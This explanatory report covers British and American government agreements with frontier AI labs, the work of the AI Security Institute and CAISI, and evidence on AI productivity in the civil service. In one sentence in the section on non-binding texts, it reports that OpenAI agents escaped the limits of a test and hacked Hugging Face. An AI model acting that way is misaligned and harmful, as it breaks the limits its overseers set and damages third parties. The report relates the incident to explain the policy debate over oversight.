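# Government partnerships with frontier AI labs and information sharing with national AI security institutes

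## What are these partnerships, and what is a national AI security institute?

Government partnerships with frontier AI labs are agreements between a state and the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A typical example is the memorandum of about 500 words that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and the UK government signed on 21 July 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, signed for the company, and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary and head of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), signed for the government (OpenAI, 2025). Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides will look for ways to use OpenAI's models in the civil service and in business, and for ways OpenAI could help build data centres and other infrastructure in the UK. They will also exchange technical information about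 the models' capabilities and risks, partly through the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

The government has a different relationship with OpenAI in each of these areas. OpenAI is a supplier of civil service tools, so officials can compare its product with a competitor's, count the hours saved and stop paying. It is a prospective investor in data centres, where the main questions are whether anything gets built and who controls it afterwards. It is also a source of information about risks, which the government can't get elsewhere because nobody outside a company has its model before release unless the company shares it.

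In practice, the roles overlap. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) includes £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic are to support it with up to £200 million in prepaid credits for using their models. On paper, the companies' contribution could be twice the government's, but the companies also set the prices of the model use that the credits cover.

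### The basic terms

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest level of general capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A model is the trained program. Training and running one takes compute, meaning specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity to run them. A lab releases a model when it lets outsiders use it through an app or a paid connection, or publishes the model's files for download. Weeks or months can pass between the end of training and release. The lab's own staff may already be using the model during that time, a practice called internal deployment.

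An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Testers might ask the model to find and exploit a software flaw, or to guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and then score how far it gets. In pre-deployment testing, an outside body evaluates the model before the developer releases it.

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. They complicate testing because a model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it. For this reason, developers often give the American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to the May 2026 release *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, which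 published the release.

### Four kinds of instrument

Governments and labs use four kinds of instrument to formalize their dealings, and much confusion about the partnerships comes from mistaking one kind for another.

The weakest is the memorandum of understanding, a signed statement of what both sides intend. The one with OpenAI is, in its closing words, "voluntary, not legally binding", so neither side could sue if the other walked away. It also leaves later purchasing decisions open, so the government doesn't have to buy anything from OpenAI, and OpenAI doesn't have to build the government a data centre. A memorandum can still give officials and company staff a mandate to start talking.

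A testing or research agreement covers more practical details, such as what the testers will examine and at what stage. The agreements that CAISI announced on 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for evaluation before and after release, testing in classified settings, and joint research. Such an agreement may bind the parties on points like confidentiality, but companies enter it voluntarily, and its terms can change with politics. NIST says the May agreements build on earlier partnerships, which were renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. An agreement's name is not a reliable guide to its content. The AI Security Institute, for example, calls its research agreement with Google DeepMind a memorandum of understanding.

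Under a purchase contract, the lab must deliver a service and the government must pay for it, and a court can enforce both duties. The contract can include terms on security or data, but its subject is the product, so buying ten thousand chatbot licences does not in itself entitle a government to early access to the next model.

Only a statute binds a company that has not agreed to anything. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill is an example, although it does not target AI labs as such. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the bill sets tougher cyber security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, covers data centres and managed IT providers, and requires firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Britain has no comparable legislation for access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s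 AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI relies on the labs' goodwill because it cannot compel a company to share a model, and that changing this would take legislation.

### From Bletchley to the present

Showing models to governments became a public commitment at the AI Safety Summit, which Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The UK, the US and other governments agreed with leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, that governments should help test new models before and after release for risks to national security, safety and society. The commitment was political, with no penalty for breaking it. That month the UK founded AISI, as the AI Safety Institute, and the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute. Both have since dropped "safety" from their names. Kyle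 renamed the British body in February 2025, in a speech in Munich, and Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security* described the change as a shift towards cyber attacks, crime and weapons development, with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory as a partner. The American body became CAISI in June 2025. In autumn 2026, around the time of the presidential order that Leong (2026) covered in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, it was formally renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

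Access to models became disputed in 2026. Executive Order 14409 introduced classified tests for models with strong cyber capabilities, and in September the White House asked labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that access resumed after 17 days. Late that month, President Trump gathered technology executives to sign a voluntary framework for self-regulation. On 30 November, three years after the Bletchley summit, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and calling for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risk.

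### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside government. It says it monitors AI development, evaluates risks to national security and public safety, works on remedies such as better safeguards, and briefs policymakers. It has over 100 technical staff, including senior people who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It recruits them despite offering lower salaries than private companies, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri count among its successes.

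The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) records that responsibility for AISI moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments, in a reorganisation announced on 22 July 2026. AISI's website still listed it under DSIT in October 2026. Responsibility for AI strategy and the adoption of AI across the public sector also went to the Cabinet Office. The reorganisation broke up DSIT, which had signed the memorandum with OpenAI a year earlier, and divided its functions among other departments. At least two of the memorandum's three subjects now belong to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, led by director general Ollie Ilott, drives overall strategy, as Civil Service World reported in *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The move brought AISI closer to the prime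 minister and put it in the same department as the officials whose job is to get civil servants using the labs' products.

Soon afterwards, at the end of September, Jade Leung stepped back from full-time posts as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, and became AISI's vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

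Civil Service World's *Spending Review* puts AISI's share of the 2025 settlement, which fixed departmental budgets for several years, at £240 million. The Budget of 28 October 2026 added £120 million. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office said that the Budget had provided another £500 million for AI security, but this sum covers AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as frontier testing.

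The individual announcements give a fair idea of what the £500 million covers. HM Treasury listed £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, which will use AI to improve the country's cyber defences, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reported a further £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will watch for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) operating outside their intended controls, and £24 million for cyber security in public services. With AISI's £120 million, these come to £314 million. Adding the £165 million biosecurity initiative, which includes the new laboratory, brings the total to £479 million, close to the announced figure. The Prime Minister's Office gave no breakdown, so it is a guess that these items make up the package. AISI's new money is about a quarter of the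 £500 million.

AISI is not a regulator. It cannot license a model, block a release or fine a company. In Narayan (2026), *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, recalled that Parliament passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them. In response, it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. With frontier AI, Britain has gone in the opposite order, setting up an inspection body without a law requiring companies to give it access.

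### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of NIST, in the Commerce Department. Like AISI, it is not a regulator. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick designated it as industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. According to the NIST release, CAISI's agreements are also meant to keep the government informed about the state of international competition in AI, a purpose that AISI does not list among its own.

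CAISI is very small for a body with that remit. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which would give AISI roughly $80 million. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. One was fired in April 2026 after only days in the job. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

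CAISI's reporting lines are now less clear than its organisation chart suggests. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the centre six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had been asking why since August. According to ABC News, some critics fear the White House could soften or bury findings to suit the industry, while others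 think being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The centre is unstable partly because it has no founding statute. An administration can rename it, redirect it or change its reporting lines largely as it likes. In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

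### Similar bodies elsewhere

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count comparable organisations in 10 other countries, often set up with British help. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada each have an AI safety institute (Canada's shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American body), and France has a National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the UK, the two governments agreed to advance the partnership between Britain's AISI and America's CAISI by working on measurement and standards, improving understanding of the most advanced models, and exchanging staff.

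The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, is part of the European Commission and helps enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so its officials have legal authority when they ask a lab for information.

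## What do the agreements commit each side to?

By March 2026 Britain had signed AI memoranda with Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Cohere and the chipmaker NVIDIA, as well as the July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI, according to a ministerial answer republished on Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026) page. The four with companies that build language models are short, public and non-binding. Their wording still matters because Parliament, the press and later ministers have little else to hold either side to.

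Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed first with the UK government, on 13 February 2025. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) opens with ways to help citizens find government information online. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models to businesses and governments, signed in June. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025) is the only one of the four memoranda with its own section on defence. OpenAI signed in July and Google DeepMind in December. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) is the longest and most specific of the four.

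| | Anthropic (February 2025) | Cohere (June 2025) | OpenAI (July 2025) | Google DeepMind (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Public services** | "Collaborating to explore" AI tools for online services | Will "partner to explore" tools for civil servants; pilots "may" follow | Will look for uses across government; projects in justice, defence and education "may" follow | "Will explore" a Gemini for Government offer; "will seek to develop" a Gemini based on England's curriculum; "may" offer engineers' help |
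| **Science and skills** | Intends to explore scientific uses | Will support two fellowship programmes and give fellows its latest models | "May" explore research infrastructure and skills workshops | UK scientists "will receive priority access" to its science tools |
| **Infrastructure** | Intends to explore securing the supply chain | No terms | Will look for "potential routes" to deliver government priorities; "may" explore joining AI Growth Zones | Will support the launch of automated laboratories; no data centre terms |
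| **Security** | "Will continue" research with AISI | "May" explore research with AISI | "May" expand its work with AISI, including a new information-sharing programme | Will deepen its exchange with AISI and provide "priority technical access" |
| **Duration** | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 36 months |

### What the verbs promise

The word "will" doesn't make a promise firm by itself, because much depends on the verb after it. In the working sections of DSIT's memorandum with OpenAI, "will" introduces only commitments to collaborate or work together, and every specific item follows "may". OpenAI could therefore keep to the memorandum just by talking with DSIT, even if it stayed out of the AI Growth Zones (areas where the government speeds up planning and power connections for data centres), held no workshops and started no information-sharing programme.

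Cohere's promises are narrower but more definite. It will give its latest models and expert support to researchers on two government fellowships, one for people outside AI who want to use it in their own field and one for AI researchers coming from overseas. Anyone could check this by asking a fellow. On security, however, it said only that the work "may include exploring" research with AISI.

Anthropic uses an unqualified "will" only once on security, for research with AISI that was already under way. The new ideas are listed as opportunities to explore. One is for officials to use the Anthropic Economic Index, a dataset on how people use the company's models, to see where AI is entering the economy. This would take little effort from Anthropic, and a ministry couldn't easily collect the same data itself.

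Google DeepMind made the broadest commitments. It is to give British scientists priority access to named tools, including AlphaGenome, which predicts the effects of changes in DNA, and WeatherNext, a weather forecasting system. It is also to give AISI priority technical access to its frontier models and information on "indicators of accelerating AI progress", economic effects and emerging security risks. The indicators could matter as much as the model access, because testers can measure what a finished model does but can't see from outside whether AI is speeding up the lab's own research.

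The UK government and Google DeepMind did not define "priority". They did not specify whom AISI comes ahead of, how long before release it gets a model, whether it can test the model without safeguards, or whether the promise covers models that only the company's staff use. AISI's separate research memorandum with the company may contain some of the practical details.

The December text also has a page of general terms that the earlier ones lack. The agreement is with Google LLC of Mountain View, California, although Google DeepMind's headquarters are in London. The memorandum expires around December 2028. It creates no financial commitments, and neither side may process personal data for the other without a separate agreement. It is clearer than the OpenAI text about purchasing, as it provides that taking part will "neither advantage nor disadvantage" the company in any competition for contracts.

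Some of the new clauses may answer criticism of the OpenAI deal. Computing's *MPs want to see what's behind the curtain in government’s OpenAI deal* reported that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, called that memorandum "very thin on detail" and asked for guarantees on data security. Nothing on record shows that her complaint led to the new clauses.

### What the government gives

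The UK government commits to little. DSIT promised to collaborate and, in the UK government's memorandum with Anthropic, to put public needs, privacy and trust first when it builds AI services. It did not promise money or contracts. A company gets a minister's signature, introductions to departments that might become customers, and some influence over what officials do next.

Google DeepMind's influence is clearest with data, where it will help identify which datasets the government and scientists should prepare for use by AI, in fields such as fusion energy. In February 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked who would oversee access to such datasets, and how. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, named no overseer and said that implementation was "still in its early phases for many commitments, including AI datasets", according to Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2026).

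### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI offers governments something close to a standard partnership. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, part of its Stargate data centre programme, and aimed to start with ten countries or regions (OpenAI, 2025). The company offered to help each country build data centres, provide its citizens with a version of ChatGPT in their own language, and raise a start-up fund from local money and its own. It also promised to keep improving its security and safety controls. Partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate worldwide, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership".

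The OpenAI for Countries offer differs from Britain's memoranda, which do not call for state investment in the lab's infrastructure. Three of the four labs that signed with Britain also offered at least to continue or deepen their work with AISI. The OpenAI for Countries offer has no role for a national testing body, since its safety item covers only the company's own controls. OpenAI also coordinates the scheme with the US government, so a country that joins is dealing with both.

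The United Arab Emirates was the first to join, on terms close to the full offer. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* set out plans for a one-gigawatt computing cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and for Emirati investment in Stargate sites in the US. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that eleven countries had signed up by January 2026, each on different terms. Estonia was putting an education version of ChatGPT into its secondary schools. In Norway and the Emirates, OpenAI was working with other companies on data centres and would be the first customer of those centres.

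Chile joined on 17 November 2026 with a much lighter agreement. It covers the use of AI in public administration, training for civil servants and help for start-ups. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the agreement is non-binding, sets no investment and leaves the details for later. The US government is involved here too. OpenAI says that a Commerce Department export programme, in which the company is an anchor partner, supports the deal. Joining OpenAI for Countries can therefore mean getting anything from a training course to a power-station-sized computing site.

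Britain also counts as a member. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* presented a data centre project with the British firm Nscale as the latest part of the scheme and linked it to the July memorandum. OpenAI again made no firm commitment, saying only that it would "explore" taking up to 8,000 AI chips (GPUs) in early 2026.

### Australia and Canada

Australia's memorandum with Anthropic is closer to the British model. The text, published in April (Australian Government, 2026), provides for technical exchanges with the country's AI Safety Institute and for using the Economic Index to study mining, farming, health care and finance. Anthropic also "will align its Australian operations" with the government's published expectations for data centre developers. None of the four British texts has an equivalent promise, and it is useful because the government had already written down the standard that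 the company agreed to meet. The disclaimer is also broader than Britain's, since it rules out preferential treatment in grants and regulatory decisions as well as in procurement.

However, the institute was still being set up when Anthropic agreed to exchange information with it, and could not yet do much with that information. In late May, eight weeks after Anthropic signed, the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described the institute as "currently being established".

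Canada's agreement with Cohere is industrial policy. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) announced that two ministers had signed a memorandum to explore using AI across the federal government. The memorandum's other aim was to build up Canada's commercial capabilities "in using and exporting AI", according to Jerome's *Feds sign MOU with Cohere Inc., highlighting protection of 'digital sovereignty'* (2025). Neither aim involves testing models for danger, although Canada has a safety institute. Two months earlier, Cohere had signed a British agreement that included a paragraph on AISI. This is only one pair of agreements, but it suggests that the government decides whether a security institute is included.

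### Have the promised items arrived?

Members of Parliament have asked about results several times. In July 2025, five months after Anthropic signed, one asked about progress. Feryal Clark, then a minister at DSIT, gave no product, date or figure in her answer. She said that the department had deepened its collaboration and that Britain would be "an AI maker, not just a taker" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

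In March 2026, Narayan was asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. His reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), referred the questioner to the published texts, which contain very few such deliverables. He then gave examples of work in progress, saying that Anthropic was developing an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and that OpenAI was working with the Ministry of Justice. He also said that before releasing their models, OpenAI and Anthropic had each fixed dozens of weaknesses that AISI helped to find.

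The GOV.UK assistant is the best evidence that a memorandum had a practical result. Anthropic says that DSIT selected it to build and pilot the tool, starting with help for people looking for work, and that the project builds on the memorandum. The project closely matches the first aim of the February 2025 memorandum. Fixing the weaknesses was valuable, but it is less convincing evidence of the memoranda's effect, because both companies were already working with AISI when they signed.

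There is less evidence of activity under OpenAI's agreement. In March 2026 UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) published DSIT's reply to a freedom of information request, which said the department had "not undertaken any trials under the memorandum". The reply covers only DSIT and only trials under the memorandum, so it doesn't contradict Narayan's example from the Ministry of Justice. Valliance, the AI consultancy that made the request, used the reply to argue that businesses would hesitate to adopt AI. Still, seven months after signing the agreement, DSIT could not attribute any trials to it.

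OpenAI paused its Stargate UK infrastructure project in April. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes a company statement saying that it would go ahead when conditions such as regulation and energy costs were right. The pause did not break a promise, because OpenAI had only agreed to explore infrastructure projects.

The most tangible item in the partnership with Google DeepMind was the company's own project. The day before the memorandum was published, Google DeepMind (2025) said it would open an automated materials science laboratory in the UK in 2026. Asked about its governance, Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the company was fully funding the laboratory and that the government had no part in running it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025).

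### The case for and against non-binding texts

A memorandum is quick to sign and easy to leave, which suits a government that doesn't know which lab will have the best model next year. Engadget's sceptical *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* notes that Britain remains free to take a better offer from Anthropic. A binding promise to buy from one lab would also be hard to reconcile with open competition for public contracts, which is probably why every British text has a line on procurement.

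Besides getting officials and lab staff talking, such an agreement can influence companies and investors. If Google DeepMind withheld a model from AISI, the institute could point to the company's published promise of priority access, and the company would have to explain its decision. Investors may take a signed agreement as a sign that the government wants a project to succeed, and OpenAI cited its memorandum when it announced Stargate UK.

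Good relations may lead to unplanned commitments. None of the memoranda mentions a biosecurity laboratory, but by October 2026 Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all backing the government's new one (Koopman, 2026, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic back £100m UK AI biosecurity lab*). The earlier agreements may have made that easier to arrange, but the companies might equally have joined without them, so it is hard to tell how much credit a memorandum deserves for what follows it.

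The main objection is that both sides can announce far more than they owe. The headline of the UK government's *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments* said the company would help "turbocharge the UK's AI infrastructure and transform public services", but the closing notes to editors said the memorandum was voluntary and not legally binding. The UK government's release on Google DeepMind (2025) carried a similar note, adding that there were no financial commitments. Just above that note, the release highlighted £24.25 billion of private investment from a separate US-UK technology pact and gave the equivalent amount per minute. A hurried reader could easily connect the money with the memorandum.

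Labs' goodwill is also least dependable when a government most needs it. In September 2026 the White House asked labs to withhold new models from AISI, and no memorandum gave Britain a remedy. Onwurah had written to Narayan earlier that month, after OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. She asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) reproduces her letter in full.

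The lack of legal force doesn't explain the lack of detail, because two other memoranda that DSIT published in June 2026, with companies that are not frontier labs, are more specific. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and ElevenLabs on AI opportunities* (2026), with a company that makes artificial voices, lists the studies that AISI and the company will run, including one on whether people can tell when a voice is AI-generated. Under the *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Cisco on AI opportunities* (2026), the network equipment maker plans at least 60 placements for university students, more than 200 for students on technical courses and up to 8,000 hours of staff volunteering over four years. Each side appoints a liaison officer. A joint committee holds quarterly reviews of the work in Barnsley, the first town in the scheme, and another group prepares progress reports.

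The Cisco agreement uses verbs ("plans", "aims", "intends") that are, if anything, softer than those in the labs' agreements, and it states that neither side can claim damages if the other withdraws. But anyone will be able to count the placements in 2030. DSIT could have asked the labs for similarly checkable terms, such as the number of days before release that AISI receives a model, a named contact for the information exchange, and a yearly report to Parliament on what each side had done.

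## Do the partnerships make government more productive?

Britain's government hopes to find £45 billion a year in productivity savings across the public sector, with AI tools at the centre of the plan, as Horton reported in *UK civil servants see time savings with Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). A partnership agreement can contribute to those savings only if staff get access to a tool and use it, the tool saves them time, they spend that time on something worthwhile, and the public gets a better or cheaper service as a result. Any of these steps can fail. For example, a department could give every official a chatbot and see them finish their emails sooner, but still answer no more letters from the public than before.

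Most published figures cover access, use and time saved, which are easier to measure than what people do with the time they save.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) gives the headline British figure, an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days over a full year, based on users' own estimates. Copilot is an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. The trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024 in twelve organisations, including the tax authority and the Home Office, with 20,000 licences between them. Towards the end, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which builds the government's shared websites and online tools, asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from ranges between "none or less than 5 minutes" and "more than an hour".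 GDS took the midpoint of each range, counted the top one as 60 minutes and averaged the answers.

The trial relied on people's own estimates of the time they saved, and GDS did not compare users with staff who had no licence. The 7,115 people who replied also seem to have been keener on Copilot than other licence holders. Only 2% of them had never used it, whereas Microsoft's usage data showed that about a fifth of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If that fifth saved nothing and everyone else saved as much as the respondents reported, the average across all licences would be about 21 minutes.

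GDS acknowledged that it could not tell how people used the time they saved, which is the biggest gap in its evidence. Over 70% of users agreed that Copilot cut the time they spent on searching and mundane tasks and left more for strategic work, but this too is their own impression. The ministerial statement that UK Parliament (2025) published on 2 June was less guarded, calling the findings "eye-opening" and the methodology "robust". In its own report, GDS advised readers to weigh its self-reported savings against other research on how far such figures can be trusted.

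The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations, studied its own 1,000 licences more closely. It gave about 70% to volunteers and the rest to staff picked at random. According to its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), participants kept a diary for a week in November 2024, noting each task they used Copilot for, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without help. If a user threw away what Copilot produced, or had only taken on the task because Copilot was available, the analysts counted the time as a loss. Otherwise, an assistant that makes it easy to produce unnecessary slide decks would appear to save time.

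The 300 usable diaries covered 1,424 tasks. Copilot saved a little time on most kinds of task, and the most on written work, but scheduling and making images took longer with it. The researchers also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without, and an analyst scored the results blind. Copilot users made slides over seven minutes faster on average, but their slides were worse and needed correcting, as Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* noted.

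The department found no evidence that the time savings had made anyone more productive. Colleagues without licences had not noticed any improvement in those who had them. This is limited evidence against Copilot, because only six such colleagues took part. Even the full saving of 26 minutes is about 6% of a working day, which colleagues could easily miss.

The usage data make it hard to see how the average licence holder in this department could have saved anything like the headline 26 minutes a day. On a normal working day only 30% of licence holders used Copilot, and the average user took 1.14 actions a day. Each action would have to save nearly 23 minutes to reach the headline figure. Summarising a long meeting might save that much, but writing an email, the second most common task in the diaries, probably wouldn't.

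The department could also have run a much better test by comparing the work of the roughly 300 people it had chosen at random with that of similar staff who were not chosen. But only 54 of the diaries (18%) came from the random group, and the comparison between the groups was mainly about satisfaction. Output is difficult to measure for policy staff, but it would be easier to measure for people who process applications.

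Measuring time saved also misses some benefits. Neurodiverse staff were more satisfied with Copilot than their colleagues were, and one user with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder said it had "levelled the playing field". Both studies tested the software of late 2024. Partway through the trial, Microsoft added agents, which can work with an organisation's own data, but GDS left them out of its analysis. Today's tools may save more time than either study found, but we can't estimate how much more from these studies.

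### From minutes to money

A worked example shows how much depends on what happens to the saved time. An imaginary department has 10,000 staff, all with a licence. Each works 220 days a year at 7.4 hours a day, which reproduces GDS's 13 days. Each costs the department an assumed £50,000 a year, including pension and employer's taxes. A licence costs £150 a year, roughly the $191 per user that the US government had contracted to pay for ChatGPT, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*.

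If all 10,000 staff save 26 minutes a day over 220 working days, the department gains 57.2 million minutes a year, or about 953,000 hours. One person works 1,628 hours a year, so this is 586 staff-years, worth £29.3 million. Licences cost £1.5 million, which leaves £27.8 million. The other rows of the table show the result if the saving is halved, and then if staff put only a quarter of the saved time, or none of it, to good use.

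| Minutes saved per day | Share put to good use | Useful staff-years | Value | Value after licences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | All | 586 | £29.3m | £27.8m |
| 13 | All | 293 | £14.6m | £13.1m |
| 13 | A quarter | 73 | £3.7m | £2.2m |
| 13 | None | 0 | £0 | −£1.5m |

At these prices, a licence pays for itself if each person gains 1.3 useful minutes a day. Even if it saves only 13 minutes a day, the department needs to put just a tenth of that time to use. GDS called training essential, and the Department for Business and Trade found that people who had spent at least two hours teaching themselves were more satisfied. Training could cost as much as a year's licences, because five hours for each of the 10,000 staff would use about £1.5 million of their time.

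The value column doesn't show cash savings, because the 586 staff-years are spread across 10,000 people in 26-minute pieces and the department still pays all of them. It saves money only if it leaves posts unfilled, cuts overtime or uses fewer contractors. Otherwise, any benefit has to come from more or better work. A caseworker with a queue of applications can spend 13 minutes on the next one, but a policy adviser may just write a longer briefing, which takes longer to read.

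By the same arithmetic, office assistants of the kind GDS tested could not deliver the £45 billion target by themselves. Britain's public sector employs about six million people. If all of them, including nurses and prison officers, saved 26 minutes a day and used every minute well, the gain would be under £18 billion at the staff cost assumed here. Most of the £45 billion would have to come from changing how services work.

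### Assistants for the public

A chatbot that answers citizens' questions can improve a service directly, without relying on how officials use their spare minutes. The Government Digital Service has tested one, GOV.UK Chat, which draws only on guidance the government has published on its website. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web. In the second, 641 users of the GOV.UK app asked 2,670 questions in four weeks.

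Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%, partly through the work of GDS's data scientists and partly because the underlying models improved. Assessors marked an answer as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance, and many of the failures were incomplete answers. The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% and 88% figures apply to the same questions, about 79 of every 100 relevant questions get a fully accurate answer, 9 get a wrong or incomplete one and 12 get none. Whether that is good enough depends on the subject, because a wrong answer about visas, for example, can harm someone far more than having to make a phone call.

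GDS also says that 73% of app users found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. The app study analysed only 45 survey replies, so these percentages apparently represent 33 and 29 people. The accuracy score is based on much more data. Assessors reviewed over a thousand question-and-answer pairs in the web pilot and answers to 1,338 questions in the app.

Unlike the Copilot trials, these pilots measured the quality of what the public received. They are less informative about cost. Some users said the assistant had spared them a call to a department, but GDS doesn't report how many calls were avoided or the cost per answer. GDS also says that GOV.UK Chat outperforms widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. This comparison is useful because many people would otherwise ask ChatGPT the same question at no cost to the state.

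GDS built GOV.UK Chat itself. In a separate, more ambitious project, Anthropic is building an assistant for jobseekers, the clearest product of the British memoranda so far. It is meant to give career advice, connect people with training and explain which programmes they can use. DSIT and Anthropic are following a phased method, which the department calls "Scan, Pilot, Scale", to test and adjust the tool before a wider launch. Because the state already pays people to help jobseekers, the tool's success depends on whether users find work sooner and whether advisers can see more of the people who need them, as well as on its accuracy.

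### One dollar per agency

The US federal government has concentrated on giving agencies access to the labs' products. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services centrally for federal agencies, negotiates discounts directly with software companies under a programme called OneGov. The first frontier lab product offered this way was ChatGPT Enterprise, at $1 per agency for a year, which GSA (2025) announced on 6 August. Anthropic matched the price six days later, and GSA (2025) said the company would also provide technical support to help agencies get started. Google charged $0.47. In September xAI agreed to charge $0.42, in a deal that GSA (2025) said had the lowest price and longest duration to date.

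An agency with 10,000 users would have paid $1.9 million a year for ChatGPT at the earlier contract price of $191 per user, but paid $1 under OneGov. In a release on the later OpenAI agreement, GSA put the total savings from its AI deals at about $1.4 billion, with access for roughly 3.5 million federal employees. That is about $400 per employee. GSA gave no method for the savings figure, which presumably compares the promotional prices with normal ones. Many agencies would never have bought a licence for everyone at full price, so part of the $1.4 billion is money they would not have spent, and none of it is evidence that employees worked faster.

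Use also lags well behind access. By May 2026 agencies had placed more than 120 orders, which made the tools available to about 3.4 million people, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). OpenAI counted just over a million users, including those in state and local government.

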